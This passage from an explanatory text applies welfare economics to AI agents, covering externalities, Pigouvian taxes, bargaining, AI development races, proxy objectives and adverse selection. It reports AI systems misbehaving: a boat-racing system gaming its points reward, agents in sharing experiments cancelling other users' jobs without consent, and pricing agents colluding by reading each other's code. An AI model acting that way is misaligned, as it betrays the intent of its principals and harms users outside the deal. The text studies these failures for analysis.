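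Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that AI agents could read each other's source code and base their choices on it. A program could set a high price if its rival's code was identical to its own, and a low price otherwise. Two firms using this program would charge high prices even if they met only once, because a firm that switched to an undercutting program would immediately face a low price from its rival. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this kind of cooperation can be an equilibrium. Collusion would no longer depend on firms being patient, as the folk theorem requires, or on their being able to detect cheating, so neither requirement would protect customers. The hundred Bens could also use such programs to commit to bargaining as one.

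## Effects that carry no price

Competition pushes a price down towards what sellers pay to produce the good. If part of the cost falls on somebody else, the price doesn't include that part, however many sellers there are. A thousand independent cocoa growers could flood the village downstream as badly as a monopolist could, and probably worse, because they would grow more cocoa.

Ben's apple cores in Ana's garden were an effect without a price, and they made step 1 of the first theorem's proof invalid. When that step fails, the outcome may be inefficient, but the failure doesn't prove that it is. The amount of waste varies from case to case, and the most exact results come from the study of traffic.

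### Pigou's two roads

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two towns. In the modern version of his example, the long road always takes an hour. The short road takes one hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour when half of them do.

The short road never takes more than an hour, so everybody chooses it, and every trip takes an hour. If half the drivers moved to the long road, their trips would still take an hour, and everyone else's would take half an hour. Some drivers would gain and nobody would lose, so the original outcome is not Pareto efficient. But no driver has a reason to move, because all the benefit goes to those who stay.

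The average trip would then take 45 minutes, the lowest possible average. If a share *x* of drivers takes the short road, the average in hours is *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is smallest when *x* is one half. Pigou's drivers easily reach an equilibrium that wastes time, whereas the fifty AI agents on two identical roads failed to reach an efficient one.

The price of anarchy, a term from computer science, is the ratio of the average travel time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible average. Here it is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 on any road network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic.

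A short proof of this bound resembles the proof of the first theorem, with travel times in place of prices. If every road's travel time stayed at its equilibrium level, no other routing would take less time in total, because each driver is already on a quickest route. Another routing can therefore save time only by speeding up the roads that drivers leave. Suppose a road carries *f* drivers in equilibrium and *g* under the alternative, and each driver adds *a* minutes to everyone's trip on it. The speed-up saves *a* × *g* × (*f* − *g*) minutes, which is at most *af*²/4. In equilibrium the drivers spend at least *af*² minutes on that road, so the saving is at most a quarter of their time there. The same holds for every road, so no routing can cut the total by more than a quarter.

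The bound depends on delays being linear. If the short road flows freely until it is nearly full, the waste can be much larger. Suppose its travel time is one hour multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers on it. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour, but sending 21 percent of drivers the long way would cut the average to 17 minutes. The ratio between these two averages grows without limit as the power rises.

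Building another road can make every trip more costly, a result known as Braess's paradox. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a game in which 18 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch with a fixed cost of 210 and another that costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it. Nine drivers take each route, and every trip costs 300. A free link is then added that lets drivers use both variable-cost stretches and skip the fixed ones. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a variable-cost stretch costs 180, which is less than 210, so everyone takes the link and every trip costs 360.

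### Charging for the harm

Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people. When half the drivers are on the short road, one more driver delays the others by a total of half an hour. Suppose the government charges a toll that drivers consider as bad as half an hour of driving. The half-hour drive on the short road plus the toll is then as bad as the drive on the long road, so half the drivers use each.

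The toll alone makes no driver better off, because travel time plus any toll is still equivalent to an hour on either road. The whole gain is in the revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per driver. Everybody gains if the government returns the money equally, but nobody does if the government wastes it. This assumes that all drivers value their time equally. Otherwise the short road goes to those who will pay most to save time, who may simply be the richest.

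The same tax works for the cocoa grower. Suppose she owns ten hectares of forest. Clearing the best hectare would earn her $1,000, the next $900, and so on down to $100. Each cleared hectare does $450 of flood damage to the village. Without a tax, she clears all ten, although the last four earn only $1,000 in total and do $1,800 of damage. With a tax of $450 a hectare, she stops after six. To set the tax, the government needs to know the damage but not what each hectare would earn.

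### Bargaining and missing markets

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved may solve such problems themselves. The village could pay the grower to leave the last four hectares standing, and any sum between $1,000 and $1,800 would leave both sides better off. If the village had a legal right not to be flooded, the grower would pay it for permission to clear the six hectares that earn more than $450 each. The law determines who pays, but she clears six hectares in both cases.

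*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives the two conditions for this result. Someone must have a well-defined right over the harm, and transaction costs, such as the cost of negotiating and enforcing a deal, must be low. The outcome also depends on wealth. If the village doesn't already hold the right and can't raise $1,000, the grower clears all ten hectares.

Bargaining is much harder when many people are involved. Suppose the village has 100 households, and the last four hectares cost each of them $18 in damage. A contribution of $10 from each would be enough to pay the grower. But a household that refuses saves its $10, and the others may well make up the difference. If many households reason this way, the deal fails.

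Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that even if negotiation were free, it would not help in the paper's example, where each firm that replaces workers with AI reduces demand for every other firm's products. Each firm does best by automating, whatever the others do, so an agreement among all of them to automate less would not hold.

Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1969 that an externality is a missing market. Suppose Ben had to buy from Ana the right to drop each core in her garden, at a market price. Cores in Ana's garden would be one more good, and markets would be complete again, as the first theorem requires. But the theorem also requires traders to take prices as given, and Arrow saw that they have no reason to in a market this small. Only Ana can sell the right, and only Ben wants it.

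### Whether AI agents make bargaining cheap enough

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs. Finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them all take time, and software may do these things very cheaply. An agent can also run many negotiations at once. People might then bargain over harms that are now too small to be worth the trouble.

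*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in a board game. Entering a red or blue square requires giving up a chip of that colour, and each player starts with only one of the two colours. In one version, players could promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but could break those promises. The researchers then let the agents negotiate contracts that the game enforced, which could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

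However, the agents did poorly on boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The grower and the village are in much the same position, because the grower needs nothing from the village. The six models in the experiment date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better.

Better bargaining also doesn't mean both sides share the gains. According to *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), people with less capable agents lose money to people with stronger ones. A village with a cheap agent might pay the grower nearly $1,800.

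Cheap AI agents can also create externalities. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, applicants will send far more of them, and employers will have to spend more time reading them. Agents that browse the web similarly impose traffic costs on websites. The internet company Cloudflare now lets site owners charge agents for each visit, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to a Pigouvian tax.

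That charge is practical because a website can turn away an agent that doesn't pay, an option the village doesn't have with a flood. Easier negotiation should help most when there are few parties and their rights are clear. It doesn't give a household a reason to contribute its $10 or settle who holds the right in the first place.

### AI agents that share without prices

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when people's agents have to share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models. In each scenario they compared a single agent that served every user (a coordinator) with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

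| Shared resource | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the optimum | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged changes, relative to the optimum | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% |
| A group meal order or booking | One user's special request honoured | 44% | 88% |

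In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs of varying importance, and the budget could not cover all the jobs. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from 4 to 16. GPT and Qwen agents acted more readily, and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group gained while the users whose jobs were cut received no compensation.

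A different repair worked in each setting:

- For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.
- In the merge queue, teams reached 97 percent when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the least important change at the start.
- At the clinic, success rose to 95 percent when the agents had instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call.
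- For group orders, it helped to block checkout until the agent placing the order had read its messages. This rescued 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply ran them again.

None of these settings had prices. A researcher with an urgent job could not buy computing time from one whose job could wait, and an agent that used up the budget paid nothing for the jobs it crowded out. The experiments therefore test sharing without prices and are not evidence about how AI agents would do in a market. They also favour the coordinator, because it received every user's request directly, whereas collecting those requests would be the main difficulty with a million users.

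Telling agents how crowded a resource is does not replace a price. In a version of the two-server experiment with no breakdown, Ezaki and colleagues showed 16 agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose server A, which could handle six jobs. The ten that failed then all moved to server B, which could handle two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see these counts.

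*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on scarcity. Seven agents, built on very small language models, repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. A varied group of agents that learned from experience hardly ever overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of them, but when it could serve fewer, the simplest agents overloaded it least.

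The simplest agents had an advantage, though, because their average demand matched the capacity from the start. Each requested access at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When there is room for only one agent, this rule causes an overload about 26 percent of the time, whereas the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource 92 percent of the time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that larger commercial models often did worse than coin flips in a similar game, and that the more capable ones failed more often.

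### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use externalities to distinguish two meanings of AI alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

In their example, Mark builds a system that recommends social network posts to keep users engaged, and it increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system an incomplete objective, and better engineering might help. If he knows about the polarization and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and any pressure to change it has to come from outside, such as from laws or social norms.

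Social alignment requires a system to strike the balance between benefits and harms that society would choose, even if some people are harmed. People disagree about many such choices, so Korinek and Balwit ask AI systems to respect only the rankings that people generally agree on. They also count lower wages as an externality when AI replaces workers. This effect reaches workers through a price, so it can hurt them badly without by itself violating the first theorem.

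### Races between AI developers

A company that rushes to build a more powerful AI system may increase the risk of a catastrophe for everybody, including its rivals. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 600 in a catastrophe. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, so each can expect 50 − 12 = 38. Each company that rushes adds 4 percentage points to the risk. If only one rushes, it has a three in four chance of winning.

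| | If the rival takes care | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result from taking care | 38 | −11 |
| Expected result from rushing | 39 | −10 |

Rushing is slightly better for each company whatever its rival does, so both rush and each can expect to lose 10. A company that quit while its rival rushed would do worse, with an expected loss of 36, because it would have no chance of the prize and would still face a 6 percent risk. These figures leave out the harm to everyone outside the two companies.

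Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a more general model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the university's account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was still in the race.

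In this model, adding competitors makes everyone less safe, whereas it helps customers when firms compete on price. Limits on computing power could also backfire in the model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

These conclusions depend on how much the racers stand to gain and lose. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in the racers' own interest, and that people who think otherwise underestimate the risks and overestimate the private benefits. In the two-company example, rushing raises a company's expected prize by 25 and its expected loss by 4 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would lose 700 instead of 600, rushing would raise its expected loss by 28, more than the 25 it gains, and both companies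 would take care. If this argument is right, showing companies their true interests would slow the race, though they would still have no reason to count other people's losses.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, then became much more interested in the same practices. He compares this "Race to the Top" to Smith's invisible hand. The race can work only for practices that recruits, customers or journalists notice and care about, and Amodei accepts that there is also commercial pressure against safety.

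In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

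The delay's direct effect on the race is probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The delay could matter more if rivals respond to it, because in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads the others to slow down too.

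A rule that applied to every company would not depend on rivals choosing to respond. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. He calls these estimates very uncertain, and says that making the risk very small would probably take years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

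A Pigouvian tax on risky training could also slow every company down. The toll on Pigou's short road was easy to set because the delay from one more driver was known. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk from one more training run, and no single government could collect the tax from every company in the race.

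## AI agents given an incomplete objective

An externality harms somebody outside the transaction, but an AI agent can also harm the person it works for if its instructions leave out something that person cares about. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal. A proxy objective is the measurable goal that the agent pursues in place of what the principal wants.

### Rewards as contracts

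No employment contract can fix the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, because people don't think of every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, is incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, when OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, the system learned to score highly by circling a few targets and never finished the race.

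Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield read the first welfare theorem as a result about alignment, because it gives conditions under which self-interested trading is efficient. Anything a reward function omits is like a good without a price, and a system will use it up freely, just as the cocoa grower cleared the forest that protected the village.

Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. Suppose a firm pays a porter for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count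 that against taking them. Today's language models learn a good deal about such norms from human writing, which helps them predict objections, but a system can predict an objection correctly and still give it no weight when choosing what to do.

### Ten hours of teaching

Economists studied this problem in human workers long before it came up in AI. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores gives up bonus pay for every hour she spends on creative problem-solving, which the tests don't measure. The larger the bonus, the more she gives up, so a strong incentive for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even if test scores are a good measure of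 what they cover and she would respond strongly to the bonus.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and spends *a* hours on test preparation and *b* on problem-solving. The value to her pupils is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The value is highest, at 4.47, when she spends five hours on each. If she is judged only on test scores, she spends all ten hours on test preparation and the value falls to 3.16, a loss of 1.31, or 29 percent.

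Most of the loss comes from the last hour she moves from problem-solving to test preparation. If she starts with one hour of test preparation and nine of problem-solving, the value is 1 + 3 = 4. It rises to 4.47 as she moves the first four hours, so a school that reviewed the bonus early would have judged it a success. The value is back at 4 when she reaches nine hours of test preparation, and moving the last hour cuts it to 3.16.

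A fixed salary works only if the teacher does a reasonable job without a bonus. An AI system that learns from reward alone has no professional habits that would make it do the same. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that human agents have values of their own, whereas people program an AI system's objectives. The system therefore has no inherent conflict with its principal, but one can arise because nobody can specify the objective completely.

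Weakening the reward doesn't help either, unless something else in the system's objective competes with it. A system that maximizes test scores chooses ten hours of test preparation whether each point earns it a lot or a little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which designers can easily reward for arriving quickly but not for making room for other drivers. The designers may need to weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

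### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case, in which a person values several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and an AI system pursues a proxy that includes only some of those attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy.

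In one example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best outcome is five of each, for a total of 20. If the system instead maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

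Pushing something the objective omits to its lowest possible level need not be a disaster. The teacher can't spend less than zero hours on problem-solving, so the bonus can't make her pupils worse off by more than 1.31. But suppose an AI agent manages a charity with a budget of 10, and its objective counts only spending on projects. The actual value is the square root of that spending plus the square root of the charity's reserves or, if the charity is in debt, minus the amount it owes. An agent that can borrow 6 will spend 16, for a value of 4 − 6 = −2. If it can borrow 90, it will spend 100, for a value of 10 − 90 = −80.

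Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for losses to grow without limit as the lowest possible level of the attributes falls. For any level of value, however low, the outcomes that are at least that good and possible with the available resources must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to an outcome that is worse than the chosen level or needs more resources than are available. The condition holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to value and use up resources separately, each has returns that diminish towards zero, and raising any of them always uses at least some minimum of resources. It fails if an hour of test preparation is always worth twice as much as an hour of problem-solving. In that case ten hours of test preparation is the best choice anyway, so the proxy does no harm.

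In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, it shows that optimization would be terrible if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, but it doesn't show that they can. Second, its condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome if every best outcome keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. This is true of the teacher, whose best week includes five hours of problem-solving. It makes things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every outcome that minimizes that attribute is worse than today's. This is true if she starts from the week worth 4. But if she starts from one hour of each, worth 2, a bonus that gets her to teach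 ten hours of test preparation still helps her pupils.

### Every attribute, wrong weights

A proxy can also fail when it includes every attribute people care about but trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that, for any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling, even the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads the agent there.

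In the teacher's example, getting the diminishing returns right matters more than getting the weights right. Suppose the school scores each hour of test preparation as 1 and each hour of problem-solving as ½. The teacher still spends all ten hours on test preparation, just as she would if the score left out problem-solving. Now suppose the score is 2√*a* + √*b*, which also gives test preparation twice the weight but has the diminishing returns right. She spends eight hours on test preparation and two on problem-solving, for a value of 4.24, which is only 5 percent below the best.

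Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are exactly right about almost everything. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If the agent values three settings correctly but gives the collision the highest value, it will cause the collision. With twenty switches there would be more than a million settings, and a mistake about one of them would be enough to cause a collision. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

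### Revising the proxy or optimizing less

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes fixed, or letting people revise the proxy as they see the results. They prove that combining the two can reach the best outcome. At each step, the proxy should include only two attributes, the one that adds the most value for the resources it uses and the one that adds the least, while all other attributes stay fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

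Neth discusses a less demanding rule of stopping when things start to get worse. If the teacher started from one hour of test preparation, the school would stop her at about five. The rule requires somebody to notice the decline in time, which is difficult if pupils feel the lack of problem-solving only years later. It also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If the teacher picks at random from the 10% of possible splits with the most test preparation, the value averages 3.75, compared with 3.16 for maximizing. Ignoring the proxy and picking at random from all the splits would do better still, averaging 4.22. Random choice does this well only because most ways of dividing ten hours are fairly good, which is not true of most tasks.

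### The first theorem with AI agents

An incomplete objective can make a whole market inefficient. Suppose Ana sends an AI agent to trade her ten apples for some of Ben's ten loaves, and the agent's objective counts only loaves, so it sells every apple. Ben spends half of his loaves on apples, as he always does, so each apple sells for half a loaf. Ana ends up with five loaves and no apples, which gives her a utility of zero, while Ben has ten apples and five loaves, which gives him a utility of 50.

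Supply equals demand, and the agent has bought as many loaves as it could. But if Ana had two apples and 3.5 loaves, and Ben had eight apples and 6.5 loaves, their utilities would be 7 and 52. At the going price, Ana's bundle would be worth 4.5 loaves, which is less than the five she has. She could have afforded a bundle she prefers, so step 1 of the first theorem's proof fails.

In April 2026 Perrier restated the first theorem with conditions that rule out such cases. The proof still compares total costs, and it still needs price-taking and wants that can always be satisfied a little further. As in Perrier's version of the second theorem, somebody must settle who counts, here by deciding before trade begins which AI systems have a welfare of their own and which are tools or act for somebody else. The rights that matter to people must again have protection, unless they have a price or an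 assigned owner. The remaining conditions are these:

- **Delegation.** An agent must have the same objective as its principal. Otherwise, a charge for the difference must lead it to choose something the principal would have considered best.
- **Manipulation.** Nobody can alter what others want or believe unless a price or a rule covers the effect.
- **Verification.** Prices or institutions must take account of a product's origin and quality, who is liable for it, and whether the AI systems involved are aligned.

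If every AI system is a tool, rights are fixed and verification is complete, the result is the ordinary first theorem.

The delegation condition assumes most of what one would hope to prove. To meet it in the teacher's case, the school would have to set a charge for test preparation that made five hours her most rewarding choice. To do that, it would need to know that five hours was right, and then it could simply ask for five hours. The tax on the cocoa grower was easier to set because the government only had to know the flood damage, whereas the school would have to know the value of problem-solving, which it can't measure.

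The restated theorem lists conditions that must hold, but Perrier leaves open whether any equilibrium meets them all. Perrier also offers the theorem as a diagnostic tool, since a failed condition shows where a market may need repair.

### How large the loss can be

Perrier also gives a limit on how much a principal can lose. An option's gap is its proxy score minus its true value. The agent takes the option with the highest score, so that option scores at least as well as the truly best one. The loss in true value is therefore at most the difference between the two options' gaps, which is at most twice the largest gap in either direction. For example, suppose the proxy scores an option worth 10 at 9, and an option worth 8 at just over 9. Neither gap is much more than 1, but the agent takes the option worth 8 and the principal loses 2.

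The table compares the limit with the actual loss for the teacher under three different scores. Each score leads her to spend ten hours on test preparation, so the actual loss is always 1.31.

| Score | Difference between the two gaps | Twice the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6.31 | 13.68 |
| √*a* | 2.24 | 6.32 |
| √*a* + 1.58 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

The limit holds every time, but its size depends heavily on the scale of the score. The best week is worth only 4.47, so a limit of 13.68 or 6.32 is no help. Perrier requires the score and the true value to be on a common scale, but that scale is hard to find when nobody can measure the true value.

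*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) had already proved a tighter limit, which holds for any decision made with a proxy, in a market or not. It amounts to the true value of the best option, minus the highest score, plus the most by which the proxy overrates any option. With the score *a*, this is 4.47 − 10 + 6.84 = 1.31, which is exactly the loss, and the other two scores give the same answer. The limit is exact here because the teacher chooses the option that the proxy overrates most. The paper describes choosing an overestimated option as characteristic of decisions based on a learned proxy.

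Both limits depend on the proxy's worst errors, not its average error. At the railway junction, the average gap over the four settings is 0.25 and the largest is 1. The agent's choice results in a loss of 0.9, the full value of the best setting. If only one setting in a million had a gap of 1 and the rest had none, the average gap would be close to zero, but the loss could be just as large. Testing an agent on typical cases therefore gives little protection against this kind of failure.

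### Nobody to refuse

An omitted attribute differs from an unpriced good because a resource in a market usually has an owner who can refuse to give it up. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten units of a resource, and each earns the square root of their own holding in dollars. Ana starts with one unit and Ben with nine. A second unit would earn Ana 41 cents and cost Ben only 17, so they trade. They stop at five each, because a sixth unit would earn Ana only 21 cents and cost Ben 24, so he would refuse to sell it.

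When the teacher does her best work, she divides her ten hours in the same proportions, but nobody owns the hours of problem-solving. An optimizer that controls all ten hours can therefore take the last hour of problem-solving without persuading anyone to give it up. Neth compares omitted attributes to people left out of a bargain over fixed resources. A fair bargain would not leave all of those people with nothing, but they aren't there to ask for a share.

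Refusal protects only people who have something to withhold. The village could not refuse the flood, and the landless villagers in the starvation example had only labour that nobody needed. Trading in a market also does not protect a principal from their own agent. The agent's trading partners can refuse terms that are bad for themselves, but they have no reason to refuse terms that are bad for the principal, which is why Ben was happy to buy all ten of Ana's apples.

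## When one side of a trade knows more

An AI agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can still make a bad purchase if the seller knows something the agent doesn't. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Ana faced a small example when she couldn't tell the rotten loaves from Ben's good ones, but the damage can be much worse than that.

### A market that disappears

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof showed that hidden quality can stop people from trading at all. Suppose owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows how good a car is, and buyers know just the average quality of the cars on offer, so all cars sell at the same price.

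At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than $1,000 to them. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no cars sell. Trade would have produced an average gain of $500 a car. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money cheated customers lose.

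The market collapses completely only because the worst cars are worthless. If the worst car were worth $500 to its owner and there were plenty of buyers, the price would settle at $1,500. The average car on offer would then be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and only the best third of the cars would stay unsold.

Economists call this process adverse selection. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the claims of older customers, the healthier ones drop out and the average claim rises again.

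Sellers can sometimes restore trust with a brand name they don't want to spoil or with a guarantee, and licensing can do the same for doctors and lawyers. Akerlof warned that such institutions tend to be large, so they can concentrate power, which has its own bad effects.

### Signals and their cost

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described two more responses when it awarded Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz the Nobel prize in economics. In signalling, which Spence studied, the informed side spends money or effort to prove its quality. In screening, which Stiglitz studied, the uninformed side offers the informed side a choice that reveals what it knows.

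Suppose half of all workers produce $200 a day and the other half $100, and employers can't tell them apart. Competing employers pay everyone $150. Now a college offers a certificate that teaches nothing useful. Earning it costs a more productive worker the equivalent of $60 a day and a less productive worker $120. If employers pay $200 to workers with a certificate and $100 to the rest, the more productive workers get one, because $200 − $60 is more than $100. The less productive workers don't, because $200 − $120 is less than $100. This difference in cost is why the certificate works as a signal of productivity.

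It is also wasteful. Able workers end up with $140 and the others with $100, so both groups are worse off than when everyone earned $150. An able worker can't escape this alone, because without a certificate they would earn only $100. Real education also teaches people things and helps match them with jobs, so signalling is only part of its value.

### Insurers that sort their customers

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analysed screening by insurers. Suppose every driver has $100,000 and an accident would cost $64,000. High-risk drivers have a one in two chance of an accident, and low-risk drivers have a one in four chance. (Real accidents are much rarer, but these numbers keep the sums simple.) Drivers know their own risk, but insurers don't. Each driver's utility is the square root of their wealth, so drivers will pay to avoid risk.

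If insurers could tell the drivers apart, competition would bring the price of full cover down to the average claim, which is $32,000 for high-risk drivers and $16,000 for low-risk ones. Since they can't, one insurer might offer everyone the same policy. If one driver in ten is high-risk, the average claim is $17,600, and full cover at that price breaks even. But a rival can then charge $15,000 for a policy that leaves the customer to pay the first $10,000 of any loss. Low-risk drivers prefer this policy, while high-risk drivers stay with full cover because they would expect to pay that $10,000 more often. The rival earns $1,500 on each low-risk customer, and the first insurer is left with customers whose claims average $32,000.

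A single policy for everyone therefore can't last. The only arrangement that might last is a pair of policies, one with full cover for $32,000 and another that pays out about $10,500 after an accident and costs about $2,600. The second policy is just small enough that high-risk drivers prefer the first. Low-risk drivers would buy more cover at the same rate, but any insurer that offered it would attract high-risk drivers too. The presence of high-risk drivers thus harms low-risk drivers without benefiting the high-risk drivers themselves.

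Even this pair of policies is stable only if there are enough high-risk drivers. When half of all drivers are high-risk, a shared policy costs too much to attract the low-risk ones. When only one in ten is high-risk, low-risk drivers prefer full cover at slightly over $17,600 to the small policy. An insurer can then draw customers away from the pair by offering a shared policy, and a rival can draw customers away from that policy in turn. This market has no equilibrium, so the first theorem has nothing to apply to.

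The result assumes that each customer buys from only one insurer. Otherwise a high-risk driver could buy six of the small policies and have nearly full cover at the low-risk rate. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later modeled a market in which insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they sell and hold. They found that an equilibrium always exists in this market and is efficient. Everyone buys the same policy, and high-risk customers also buy a second one that they don't disclose.

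### What "constrained" means

The used-car market does worse than it would if everybody could see every car's quality. A planner couldn't see it either, so a fairer test is whether a planner who knew no more than the traders could improve on the market. If so, economists call the outcome constrained inefficient. Such a planner can't order the owners of good cars to sell, because nobody else knows which cars are good. The planner can only use tools that don't require this knowledge, such as a tax or subsidy on every sale.

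The government could stop workers from getting the useless certificate, for example, without knowing who is able. A tax of $50 a day on holding one would leave an able worker who had it with $90, so nobody would get one and everyone would earn $150 again.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) argued in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that competitive markets almost never pass this fairer test, though many economists had supposed they would. Their argument concerns the side effects of price changes. Suppose there are 1,500 cars worth between $500 and $2,000 to their owners, with one car at each dollar value. At the market price of $1,500, owners sell 1,000 of them. Now suppose the government pays a subsidy of $1 on each sale.

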